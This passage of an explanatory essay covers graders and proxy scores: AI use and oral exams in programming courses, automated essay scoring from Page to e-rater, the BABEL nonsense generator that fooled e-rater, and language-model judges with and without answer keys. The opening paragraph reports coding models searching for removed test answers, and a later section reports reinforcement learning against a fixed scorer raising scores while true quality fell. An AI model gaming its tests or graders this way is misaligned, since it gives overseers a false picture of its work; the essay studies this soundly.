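Gui removed the answers from the test environment and found that nearly every model still searched for them, mostly on the hardest problems. He thinks models learned this habit in training environments where answers had leaked. That is plausible, but he observed only the finished models, not their training.

Wei's law allows for these failures, because a test suite that models can game does not track quality closely. But this is hard to know beforehand, since tests can be fast, cheap and widely accepted and still have gaps that appear only after a model has trained on them. Even so, programming tests have been good enough for developers to build models that outscore the best human contestants, so the premise that a good grader can guide a search has held up well in this field.

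### What a passing program shows about a student

A test suite gives the same mark whoever wrote the program. Teachers used to take a good homework mark as evidence that the student could program, but that evidence is now much weaker. *Revisiting the Performance of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Introductory Object-Oriented Programming Assessments* (Lepp and Kaimre, 2026) evaluated five AI systems on the tests and exam of a first-year course at the University of Tartu. All five scored above the student average, and those systems are already out of date.

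Even before ChatGPT, passing the tests did not guarantee that a student understood the program. Sarne and colleagues cite a study from that period in which about a third of beginners whose programs passed the tests struggled to explain their own code. *Three Years with Classroom AI in Introductory Programming* (2026) found that assignment scores in one course were already consistently high and tightly clustered before students had AI, and remained so afterwards. Students could resubmit until their programs passed every test.

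The Purdue data show the change more clearly. Argus, the detection system that Racovan and colleagues built, looks for signs of AI use, such as language features the course has not taught and sudden bursts of new code. The correlation between these signs and exam scores fell from 0.16 in spring 2020 to −0.54 in spring 2026. That term, staff reviewed the evidence by hand and flagged 267 of 584 students, or 45.7%. The flagged students averaged 61.9% on supervised exams, and the others averaged 73.5%.

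Students who were already struggling may have turned to AI more often, so the gap doesn't measure how much AI harmed their learning. The Decoder's *The AI coding tutor paradox grows* reports better evidence from an Anthropic experiment, in which software developers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar Python library scored 17% lower on a later knowledge test than a control group without AI.

Studies of grades across whole universities conflict. Igor Chirikov found that A grades rose sharply after ChatGPT's release in courses with a lot of writing and coding. According to The Decoder's *AI is inflating student grades*, the rise was 16 percentage points larger where homework counted for more of the grade. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found no robust increase in grades in data on 138,386 University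 of Michigan students, and ruled out an average effect of more than 0.11 points on a four-point scale. One possible reason is that instructors had been moving away from take-home work since the pandemic.

Failures have risen in some computing courses at Berkeley. The UCLA Faculty Association's *Sliding into a problem* (2026) quotes a student newspaper's report that 35.3% of students in one introductory course failed in spring 2026, up from no more than 10% in each of the previous two springs. Instructors cited reliance on AI, as well as weak mathematical preparation and understaffing.

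Some courses now allow AI at home and then ask students about the code they handed in. *Ensuring Computer Science Learning in the AI Era* (2026) describes closed-book quizzes on the submitted code that count for more than the assignments. Students who reported using more AI did no better or worse on the quizzes. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026) found that exam scores did not change significantly when a first programming course permitted AI and added interviews about students' code.

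Interviews take a lot of staff time. Sarne and colleagues mention a course in which 21 staff spent about 180 hours giving 628 students two five-minute oral exams each. At Bar-Ilan, they used language models instead of staff. Each student sat in a controlled room for up to 16 minutes and typed answers to three questions about specific lines of their own program, such as how the program handled errors when creating four new processes. Each sitting cost at most $1.37 on average.

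These exams distinguished between students much better than the tests did. Among students who expected the tests to decide their grade, the median test score was 100 on both exercises that had tests, and the middle half of the scores spanned only two points. Oral scores varied widely. They correlated with students' average grades across their degree (0.42), but hardly at all with the quality of the code the students had submitted. Sarne and colleagues did not compare the system's marks with human examiners' marks, so it is unclear how accurately the system judged each student's understanding.

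Other instructors have given homework less weight. One instructor, writing in htmx's *Universities and AI*, cut assignments from 60–80% of the grade to 50% and now regards them mainly as practice. Gureckis Lab's course page *In-Person Exams* gives AI coding models as the reason for holding four exams in class, without phones or laptops. The exams are multiple choice, and a machine still marks them.

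## Student essays scored by machine

A computer can't check an essay by running it, as it can a student's program, so the earliest essay-scoring software predicted the marks that teachers would give. Ellis Page began building this software, called Project Essay Grade, at the University of Connecticut in December 1964 and published his first results in 1966.

### Trins and proxes

Page's *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (1967) uses *trin* for a quality that interests human judges in its own right, such as apt word choice. Computers of the 1960s could seldom measure a trin directly, but they could measure a *prox*, an approximation or correlate of the trin, such as the proportion of uncommon words. A mark built from proxes is a *proxy score*, which correlates with quality but does not measure it directly.

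In Page's first trial, at least four teachers independently judged each of 272 essays by American pupils in grades 8 to 12. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and a program measured 30 proxes in each essay. These are some of the proxes' correlations with the teachers' marks, where 1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relation and −1 is a perfect opposite.

| Prox | Correlation with teachers' marks |
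|---|---|
| average word length | 0.51 |
| number of commas | 0.34 |
| length of essay | 0.32 |
| spelling errors | −0.21 |
| number of apostrophes | −0.23 |
| words on a list of common words | −0.48 |

Page then used *regression*, a standard method for finding the weights that bring a weighted sum of measurements closest to known results. Here is a toy version with two proxes and four essays that a teacher marked out of six.

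| Essay | Length (hundreds of words) | Average word length (letters) | Teacher's mark | Formula's mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.75 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.25 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3.25 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.75 |

The two long essays average 4 and the two short ones 2.5, so an extra 200 words go with an extra 1.5 marks, or 0.75 per hundred words. In the same way, an extra letter per word goes with 1.5 marks. The formula is

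mark = 0.75 × length + 1.5 × word length − 5.75

These weights minimize the total squared error on these four essays. A new 300-word essay whose words average 4.6 letters would score 2.25 + 6.9 − 5.75 = 3.4.

With 30 proxes, Page's formula correlated 0.71 with the teachers' marks. He also tested it on 138 essays he had not used to set the weights. In a table headed "Which One is the Computer?", he printed the correlations between the program and four human judges. They ranged from 0.44 to 0.61, and readers could not tell from them which judge was the program.

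The same 30 counts predicted teachers' ratings of creativity (0.71) about as well as their ratings of ideas (0.72). Pupils who wrote creatively presumably also tended to write more and use longer words, which is enough to produce a correlation even though a count of commas does not measure creativity.

### From e-rater to language models

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE exam for applicants to American graduate schools, later built a scorer called e-rater on the same principle. It measures about a dozen features, including grammatical errors, sentence variety and vocabulary sophistication, and combines them by regression.

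Some of e-rater's features measure less than their names suggest. Perelman's *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* explains that the measure of organization counts the essay's main parts, which are usually paragraphs, and the measure of development is their average length. *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment* (Zhong, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the program takes the logarithm of each. Since log a + log b = log ab, adding the two gives the logarithm of the essay's total length.

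Length predicts human marks on timed tests. Perelman found that it accounted for 40% to 60% of the variation in scores when students had 25 minutes to write on a topic they had not prepared. With an hour, the figure fell to about 20%, and with 72 hours to 10% or less. A scorer that relies on length therefore depends on a pattern specific to short exams.

A language model can score an essay without this fitting. The user supplies the essay, instructions and perhaps a rubric, and the model returns a mark. At first this worked worse than the older feature-based methods, as *When Automated Assessment Meets Automated Content Generation* (2023) noted of ChatGPT. But unlike Page's program, a language model processes the words in order and can respond to what they mean.

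### How closely machines agree with human markers

Human markers don't agree closely either. Education Week (1995), citing an article Page co-wrote, reported that two judges' scores for the same essays typically correlate at only about 0.50 to 0.60. One study of British psychology degrees found correlations of 0.47 to 0.93 between first and second markers in compulsory courses.

Correlation has a weakness as a measure of agreement. A marker who gives every essay exactly ten points too few still correlates perfectly with the right marks. Researchers therefore often use *quadratic weighted kappa*, or QWK:

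QWK = 1 − (average squared gap between the two markers) ÷ (average squared gap if their marks were paired at random)

Perfect agreement gives 1. A scorer that gave every essay the same mark would get 0, even if that mark was the class average.

In an earlier study, Tamara Tate and colleagues compared ChatGPT with human markers on 1,800 history and English essays from middle and high schools. According to Jacobs, they judged ChatGPT "probably as good as an average busy teacher" but not yet accurate enough for final grades or high-stakes tests.

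Later results vary widely. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025, most of which used OpenAI's models. Quadratic weighted kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.97, with most values above 0.30. Correlations ranged from 0.05 to 0.91, with many between 0.50 and 0.80. Only seven of the studies clearly concerned essays that tested knowledge of a subject, while 55 concerned language learning. Li and colleagues concluded that agreement depends heavily on context.

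A model's scores can be accurate on average but useless for assessing individual students. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025) found that DeepSeek v2 had little overall bias, but its scores had a near-zero correlation with human judgments.

The most informative recent test comes from Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*. In March 2026, they had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments that three British universities had already marked. They tried 27 versions of the instructions on a fifth of the assignments, then tested each model's best version on the rest. The table gives the model with the highest QWK at each university. Marks are out of 100.

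| University | Assignments tested | Best model | QWK | Correlation | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 106 | GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 5.0 points |
| Nottingham | 138 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 5.9 points |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 364 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 8.3 points |

The Cambridge correlation is within the range for pairs of human markers, and the other two are just below that range. Giving the models the university's full rubric helped none of them and made Gemini's marks clearly worse.

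All three models bunched their marks together. When human markers put two assignments ten points apart, the models put them only about three points apart. The models gave about 12 points too many to work that humans had marked below 50, and about 12 too few to first-class work (70 and above). Telling the models to avoid this did not help. Stretching the marks afterwards restored their spread but increased the average error, because it also magnified the mistakes.

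Corsi and colleagues also measured 33 features of each text, such as word count, range of vocabulary and readability. Together with the university, these features explained 32% to 37% of the variation in each model's marks but only 11% in human marks. Some of that gap may reflect noise in the human marks. But complex sentences were associated with higher marks from the models and had no detectable association with human marks, so language models still seem to rely partly on proxies for quality.

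Style can affect a machine's score even when the content stays the same. Jadhav (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, added grammatical errors, informal language or non-native phrasing to students' answers without changing what they said. The two models tested scored the altered essays 0.64 to 4.25 standard deviations lower, despite instructions to avoid this bias. A teacher might reasonably deduct marks for grammar, but a scorer that does so against instructions is hard to use for judging ideas.

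### Why an essay scorer could not write

Project Essay Grade consisted of 30 measurements and a set of weights, and could not produce a sentence. Page attributed his success to this, since grading did not depend on "any large, language-generating system". He contrasted it with machine translation, which did depend on such a system and was going badly. His programs largely ignored word order. Shuffling the words of the best essay in the class would not change its length or average word length.

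Using the scorer to guide a search, as programmers do with test suites, could produce bad essays, because a high score does not define a good essay. A filled Sudoku grid that passes the checker is a solution by definition, but regression shows only that, among essays of the kind students write, those with certain features tended to get better marks. In the toy formula, the word "education" repeated 400 times would score 0.75 × 4 + 1.5 × 9 − 5.75 = 10.75 out of six. The formula came from essays whose words averaged four or five letters, which provide no evidence about essays whose words average nine.

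Perelman, a former director of writing programs at MIT, showed that real automated scorers can give nonsense high marks. In 2014 he and three undergraduates built the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator (BABEL), which takes up to three keywords and produces grammatical-looking nonsense full of long, rare words. One essay includes the question "Why is imaginativeness so pulverous to happenstance?" Perelman (2020) says in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that the team needed only four weeks, meeting once a week, to get high scores from all four scorers they could access. One of them, MY Access!, gave a nonsense essay on privacy strong marks for "focus and meaning", according to the education blog Curmudgucation (2014).

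Perelman paid to submit BABEL essays to ETS's practice site for the GRE, where e-rater marked them out of six. *BABEL Generator* lists 38 scores: 16 sixes, 18 fives and 4 fours, an average of 5.3. The site's automatic comments on top-scoring essays included praise for "a clear and insightful position". The four essays that scored 4 were the shortest, all under 540 words, while 14 of the 16 sixes had between 950 and 999 words. The site rejected one further essay for being too long.

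BABEL's makers knew roughly what e-rater measured, so they could write a program that produced text with those features. The results were not essays, even though e-rater gave them high marks.

### ETS's reply

ETS confirmed the problem on a much larger scale. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, generated 106,239 BABEL essays for 100 exam questions. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5. A 2016 version with new features, including one for coherence, gave somewhat lower marks, but they were still far too high.

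They explain that e-rater adds up the values of its features without checking whether the combination is normal. BABEL essays have no spelling mistakes, plenty of linking phrases and an impressive vocabulary, so the sum is high. But the vocabulary is so strange that its measurements don't overlap with those of real essays. Cahill and colleagues used this difference to train a detector, which correctly sorted all 41,260 essays in a test set into BABEL's and students'. On 434,656 essays from real examinations, it flagged fewer than a hundred, nearly all of which human markers had given the lowest mark or judged unscorable.

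They also tried a more general method, which measures cohesion, or how closely an essay's words are related in meaning. On four of five examination tasks, the most cohesive BABEL essays were only about as cohesive as the least cohesive student essays. On the fifth, a summary comparing two sources, the two groups overlapped considerably.

Perelman replied that the detector solved a problem that didn't exist, because nobody can run BABEL in an examination room. He had built BABEL to show that e-rater ignored meaning, and students could exploit that by memorising long words and padding their paragraphs. He pointed out that the 2016 version still gave a 5 to about three-quarters of the nonsense essays on a test for trainee teachers.

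ETS can fairly reply that a BABEL essay would have failed the actual GRE. When Perelman was writing, a trained person read every GRE essay, and a second person replaced e-rater if its score differed much from the first person's. This protected candidates' results, but by relying on it ETS conceded that e-rater could not be trusted alone. Not every attempt to game the scoring succeeds, either. When ETS researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, 80% to 90% of the scores stayed the same.

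In 1966, Page asked whether a shrewd student could earn a high mark just by supplying whatever the program measured. Beigman Klebanov and Madnani (2020), who work at ETS, recall his question in *Automated Evaluation of Writing* and describe the contest between students and developers since then as a "cat-and-mouse game".

### Choosing the text with the best score

We can calculate how much a proxy score helps someone who isn't trying to cheat. Suppose a writer produces N texts and keeps the one with the highest score. Measure both the score P and the true quality G in standard deviations from their averages, and suppose they are *jointly normal* with correlation r. This means that each follows a bell curve and that

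G = rP + √(1 − r<sup>2</sup>) × Z

where Z is the part of quality that the score misses. Z averages zero and is independent of P, so picking the highest P does nothing for Z. The expected quality of the chosen text is therefore r times the expected value of the highest score. With a perfect scorer, r is 1 and the gain is the whole of that value. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, prove this result and confirm it by simulation.

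| Texts to choose from | Gain with a perfect scorer | Gain with r = 0.71 | Gain with r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.78 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.30 | 1.62 |

The gains are in standard deviations of quality. A writer using a scorer with r = 0.5 would need nearly 600 texts to do as well as someone choosing perfectly from ten. But the gain keeps growing with the number of texts, so on these assumptions even a poor scorer can guide a search if the writer supplies enough honest attempts.

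Deliberate gaming breaks the assumptions. The correlation describes a population of texts in which long words and good arguments tend to go together because able students produce both. Someone who replaces short words with long ones raises P without improving the argument. The missing part Z then falls as P rises, instead of being independent of it, and quality stays the same, or falls if the new words are wrong. BABEL's essays do not come from that population, so the correlation doesn't apply to them.

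A search can run into the same problem even when nobody intends to cheat, because the more texts it examines, the more likely it is to find one that exploits a flaw in the scorer. Reddy and Karmakar showed this with short computer programs, whose true quality they could measure by running them. Their proxy scorer rated a program only by which instructions it contained. As the number of candidates grew, the quality of the chosen program peaked at around 512 candidates, and by 2,048 it was barely better than a program picked at random. When they chose by running the programs instead, quality rose from 0.08 to 0.83 over the same range.

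In a larger set of programs, quality levelled off instead of collapsing, so it does not always peak and then fall. The correlation can also understate how useful a scorer is for selection. Some language-model judges with a correlation of only about 0.12 achieved 74% of the possible gain from 32 candidates, because they were good at picking the best ones. Training a model against a scorer is riskier than using the scorer to select. When Reddy and Karmakar used reinforcement learning to train a model against a fixed scorer, the scores kept rising while the measured quality fell by 90%.

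### Speed and consistency against the teachers' objections

One argument for machine scoring is that it would reduce teachers' workload. Ravitch (2013), in *Should computers grade student essays*, mentions that ETS's software could grade 16,000 essays in 20 seconds. A teacher spending ten minutes on each would need about 2,700 hours. Page hoped that such speed would let students get comments on several drafts, and Tate thinks it could make setting more writing practical for teachers. Beigman Klebanov and Madnani describe the research on whether the comments improve students' writing as inconclusive.

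Machines are also consistent. When Corsi and colleagues had each model mark 165 assignments five times, the marks barely changed. This removes the luck of getting a tired or severe marker, but a scorer that always takes 12 points off first-class work is unfair to the best students.

The National Council of Teachers of English, a US professional association, opposed machine scoring in *Machine Scoring Fails the Test* (2013). Its main objection was that computers could not recognise logic, clarity, accuracy, humour or the quality of evidence, so teachers would have to neglect these and teach what the software counted. This was a fair description of the scorers of the time. Barkaoui and Woodworth cite a finding that content accounted for only 1% to 6% of the variation in scores from Criterion, the classroom version of e-rater. The objection fits language models less well, though their sensitivity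 to sentence complexity suggests that it still partly applies.

The council also questioned the evidence from agreement between human and machine scores. Testing companies train human markers to work quickly and uniformly, for example by telling them not to judge whether an essay's facts are right. The council argued that if people mark like computers, close agreement between the two is no great achievement. This is a good reason to prefer studies like Corsi and colleagues', which use marks from ordinary university grading.

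The council also objected that students would conclude their writing was not worth their time if it was not worth anyone's time to read, since people write to communicate with someone. Better software cannot answer this objection, because it does not concern accuracy, but a teacher could partly answer it by letting the machine mark practice drafts and reading the final version themselves.

The purpose of the mark matters for the other objections too. An inaccurate mark on a draft does little harm if the student can ask the teacher about it, but an inaccurate examination mark may lose the student a university place. Even Perelman, who wanted ETS to stop using e-rater on several examinations, saw great potential for computers to help students revise.

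### When one model can both write and score

Language models, unlike e-rater, were trained to write, mainly on human writing and human feedback. Zhong and colleagues, most of whom worked at ETS, had ten language models write 200 essays each on two GRE questions. E-rater and professional GRE markers both scored the essays, and the markers did not know that machines had written them. Four of the six results follow.

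| Writer | Human markers' average | e-rater's average |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.78 | 5.08 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.42 | 5.00 |
| Llama 13B | 1.82 | 4.04 |

The newest of these models date from 2024, so the human marks are a poor guide to how well machines write now, but the two columns are still worth comparing. E-rater gave all ten models higher average marks than people did. Human markers gave more than three-quarters of the Llama essays a 2 or lower, while e-rater gave more than three-quarters of them a 4 or higher. Zhong and colleagues explain that the essays had almost faultless language but shallow content, and that e-rater's features were adequate only for essays by people, in which good language and good content usually go together. E-rater gave GPT-4o's essays an average of 5.32, the same as it gave Perelman's 38 nonsense essays, though the nonsense essays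 were much longer.

Language models used as scorers have a similar tendency to rate GPT's writing above human writing, according to a study by Bevilacqua and colleagues cited in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026). GPT may simply have written better, but the paper also cites Wataoka and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 gave higher scores to texts with low *perplexity*, meaning texts whose words a language model can easily predict. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity, so it could score higher without the scorer identifying its source. A student with an unusual style could lose marks because their words are harder to predict.

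Many students now submit essays written partly by AI. Inoshita and colleagues had a GPT model revise each of 1,375 student essays in three ways. The revised essays scored better for quality but became more alike in some respects. Variation in how they linked ideas fell by 70% to 78%. The effect depended on the instructions, and asking for stronger arguments and counterarguments made the depth of argument more varied. Another GPT model took these measurements, so they may share the biases of machine scoring. If they are roughly right, style will become less useful for scoring essays as more students revise with AI.

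Students can also use a scorer to guide their revisions. Corsi and colleagues cite a survey in which 88% of British undergraduates had used AI in preparing assessed work, and note that students often ask it to estimate the quality of their essays. If a university marked with the same model and similar instructions, a student could revise and rescore an essay at home until the predicted mark stopped rising, much as the searcher did with the multiple-choice test and its hidden key. The essay would probably improve, but not by as much as its mark.

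Using a second company's model to check the marks would offer limited protection. The three models that Corsi and colleagues tested all erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. The models also agreed most at Manchester Metropolitan, where their marks were least accurate.

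## Language models as markers, with and without an answer key

Early essay scorers could mark but not write because they only measured features of a text. A CAPTCHA program could mark a test that it couldn't pass because it started from the answer. CAPTCHAs are the tests that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University coined the name in the early 2000s, from "completely automated public Turing test to tell computers and humans apart". The original kind worked like this:

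1. The program chose a random string of characters, such as 7KQX2M, and stored it.
2. It drew the characters as a picture, bent them and added stray lines.
3. The visitor looked at the picture and typed the characters.
4. The program compared the visitor's reply with the stored string.

The program used the stored string as an answer key, so it could grade responses without reading the picture. Drawing bent letters takes little code, but the software of the time could not reliably read them. Guessing was impractical because six characters chosen from 26 letters and 10 digits can make about 2.2 billion strings. Similarly, the owner of an RSA key doesn't have to factor the number because they started with its two primes.

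For some years, CAPTCHAs were a clear counterexample to the claim that any program able to grade a task can also do it, but machines now pass them. In 2014 Google reported that its software could read the hardest distorted text in its own CAPTCHA with 99.8% accuracy. CAPTCHAs make such software easier to build, because a program that draws them can supply any number of pictures with answers, which developers can use to train a reader. The grader therefore helped people build a separate program that could do the task, but the grader still could not read.

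### Marking with a key and without one

A language model with an answer key can mark by comparison, as the CAPTCHA program did, and can also cope with differences in wording.

*Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) measured how much the answer key matters. Six question-answering systems each answered 755 questions about a type of solar cell. Some questions asked for a single figure from one paper, and others for the median across many papers. The answer key came from a database of 45,441 device records. Only 20.4% of the systems' 4,530 answers were right. Claude Opus 5.5 and two small open models then marked the answers with the key, with the passages each system had retrieved, or with neither.

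Since most of the answers were wrong, a marker that rejected everything would have given the right verdict 79.6% of the time. Han and colleagues therefore used *Cohen's kappa*, which allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Given only the question and answer, Opus gave the right verdict 84.9% of the time. A marker that accepted the same number of answers at random would have been right 66% of the time, so kappa is (0.849 − 0.660) ÷ (1 − 0.660) = 0.56.

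| Marker | Material supplied | Kappa | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | answer key | 0.98 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | retrieved passages | 0.58 | 8.9% | 33.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | neither | 0.56 | 11.1% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | answer key | 0.67 | 10.3% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | neither | 0.09 | 45.7% | 41.1% |

When given the passages, Opus estimated the systems' overall accuracy at 20.8%. This was almost exactly right, but only because its two kinds of error cancelled out. Qwen3-14B, given neither the answer key nor the passages, gave its highest marks to the system that looked nothing up, which was right 4.2% of the time.

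This was a particularly hard test of marking without a key. Eight short passages are not enough to check a median over hundreds of papers, so Opus's failures probably reflect missing data more than a lack of skill. Passages can help when they contain the fact in question. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a model examined an answer three times and found nothing wrong, but flagged it when it could compare the answer with three source passages.

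### Questions the marker cannot answer itself

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can mark questions it cannot answer. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Six language models answered them all, and three people judged each answer. Five of the models then acted as markers.

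One question concerns Abigail, who leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023. She pays $3,000 at the start, $9,000 a year later and $9,000 at the end. How much should she record as an expense for 2023? The rule spreads the total of $21,000 evenly over the two years, which makes $10,500 a year and $7,875 for the nine months to December. A marker who did not know the rule could easily accept $3,000, the amount she paid that year. With the answer key, the marker only has to look for $7,875.

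The table shows each marker's kappa with the human judges, separately for questions the marker had answered correctly and questions it had answered incorrectly.

| Marker | Answered correctly, no key | Answered correctly, with key | Answered wrongly, no key | Answered wrongly, with key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |

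Without an answer key, the models marked questions poorly when they could not answer them. A key written by a person removed most of the difference in marking quality between these questions and the ones they could answer. When GPT-4o used its own answer as the key, its kappa on the questions it had got wrong was only 0.13. These models date from 2024, and newer ones can answer more questions, but there will still be some they can't answer.

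Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, offer a mathematical explanation. They suppose that a marker without a key works out its own answer and accepts the student's answer if the two match. Let c be the chance that the marker's answer is right, and let k be the number of possible answers. The marker accepts a right answer with probability c. It accepts a wrong one only if it has made the same mistake, which has probability (1 − c)/(k − 1) if its mistakes are spread evenly. The chance that it scores a right answer above a wrong one, counting ties as half, is then

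½ × (1 + c − (1 − c)/(k − 1))

On a four-option question, a marker that is right 70% of the time accepts 70% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, so the formula gives 0.8. A marker that is right 25% of the time, which is no better than guessing, accepts 25% of each, and the formula gives 0.5, the same as a coin flip. If the marker and the student tend to make the same mistakes, the result is worse than the formula predicts.

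In their experiments, marking was no better than chance on research mathematics but usable on factual questions and graduate-level science. The formula does not apply to every task because, as they point out, a marker can sometimes reject an answer without solving the problem, for example when the units are wrong or one step of a proof fails.

A key also helps with proofs, but less. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in correct solutions to six problems from the 2025 US olympiad. Experts marked the 48 resulting proofs out of seven, and their agreement with each other had a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.76. No model reached 0.70 against the experts, even with a correct solution and a marking scheme, and none exceeded 0.53 without them. A marker can check a numerical answer by comparing it with the key, but marking a proof still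 requires finding the flaw in a long argument and deciding how many points to deduct.

### When the key is wrong

A wrong answer key can be worse than none. Krumdick and colleagues had to correct the GPT-4-written keys for 15 of the 40 benchmark questions they used, because the keys were wrong or had faulty reasoning. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five markers' kappa was 0.46 without a key, 0.69 with a correct human-written key and 0.21 with a subtly wrong one.

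Models do not always follow the key, however. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct keys with wrong ones and asked models to mark strictly by the key. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy in marking by the key fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. The models often rejected answers that matched the key but contradicted what they had learned in training. GPT-5's accuracy stayed above 95% on every set.

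*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found the opposite. Models given a deliberately false solution followed it, and sometimes gave almost no marks to students who were right. The results probably differ because a model can recall a familiar scientific fact but has to work through a physics problem to refute a false solution.

A single reference answer can also be too narrow a standard. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) found that a small marking model given a reference answer was 88% accurate on questions with one correct answer. On tasks about following precise instructions, which different responses can satisfy, it was 28% accurate with a reference answer and 50% accurate with a checklist.

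### How researchers measure the generation-verification gap

The *generation-verification gap* is the difference between how often a model recognises a correct answer and how often it produces one. Researchers measure it in two main ways.

One way to compare producing answers with grading them is to test both on the same facts, as *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) does. A model might have to answer "What is the capital of France?" and, separately, "Is Paris the capital of France?" The test also asks about wrong answers, since a model that always agreed would otherwise get full marks. The wrong answers have to be plausible, such as "London", because "Banana" would be too easy to reject.

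Scores for producing answers and for checking them are not directly comparable, because guessing gets half of the yes-or-no questions right and almost none of the open ones. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the correct final score 50% of the time. When checking proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones, an average of 84%, where guessing would average 50%. If we rescale so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 100, GPT-5.4 scores 68 for checking and 50 for producing, which narrows the gap from 34 points to 18.

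The other method is to have a model make several attempts and choose the best, then compare the accuracy of its choice with that of an average attempt. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) credits an influential version of this measure to a 2024 paper by Song and colleagues. Suppose a model gets a question right 40% of the time and makes two independent attempts. Both are right 16% of the time, and exactly one is right 48% of the time. If the model picks the right one in four out of five cases where only one is right, its final answer is right 0.16 + 0.8 × 0.48 = 54% of the time, about 14 points more often than an average attempt.

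These methods can give different results. If a model makes the same mistake on every attempt, choosing among its attempts doesn't help, even if it would mark the right answer as correct when someone else supplied it.

### Facts

Davidson and colleagues also studied how the gap arises. They invented 150 facts (for example, that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease) and wrote ten sentences expressing each. They trained eight open models on the sentences, then tested whether the models could name the cure and whether they could confirm or reject a proposed one.

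All the models learned to check the invented facts before they could produce them. With enough training the gap usually closed, but it opened again when the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, because the models' ability to produce the invented facts declined faster than their ability to check them.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 showed similar patterns on real facts. They did well at both tasks on widely reported facts, such as recent share prices, but struggled with winning lottery numbers, whatever the year. More reasoning made little difference to overall accuracy at either task. This makes sense, because a model cannot work out the score of an old basketball game it does not remember.

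Models can also be worse at checking answers than at producing them. Davidson and colleagues changed the cure for an invented disease and trained models on the new version, which never stated that the old cure was wrong. The models then named the new cure when producing an answer, but accepted both cures when checking one.

### Writing the standard and applying it

A marker sometimes has to write the answer key as well as use it. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the two jobs. In one test, a model received a list of 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". It had to either judge the words one at a time or list all the words that fit.

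They scored both with *F1*, which penalises missing items and wrong inclusions:

F1 = 2 × number of correct items listed ÷ (number listed + number that should be listed)

If five words fit the rule and a model lists four words, three of which are correct, its F1 is 6/9, or 0.67. Between the Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 72 billion parameters, F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging words and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing them, so the larger models were still much better at judging whether words fit the rule than at listing the words that do.

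The models could express the rule correctly in code, with an F1 of about 0.99 when the researchers asked for a short program that applied it. Reasoning before answering also helped, reducing GPT-5.1's gap from 0.26 to 0.01. The main results come from models that had to answer immediately, so they don't show how well a model can do when it reasons first.

The problem was harder to fix for code, where no short rule defines a correct program. Models that judged programs well (F1 of 0.74 to 0.90) wrote test suites that accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs. Their tests often enforced requirements that were not in the instructions. Reasoning reduced this gap for Claude Opus but did not help GPT-5.1.

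Most errors in the keys were omissions, which are hard to catch. A reviewer can see a wrong entry and question it, but finding a missing one means redoing much of the work. When researchers planted both kinds of error, the models detected wrong entries six to seven times as often as omissions. For test suites, a simple safeguard is to run each one on a program known to be correct and discard any suite that rejects it. This cut the rejection rate for correct programs from 58–92% to 5% or less, but only 5–39% of the suites passed this check.

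### Creative writing

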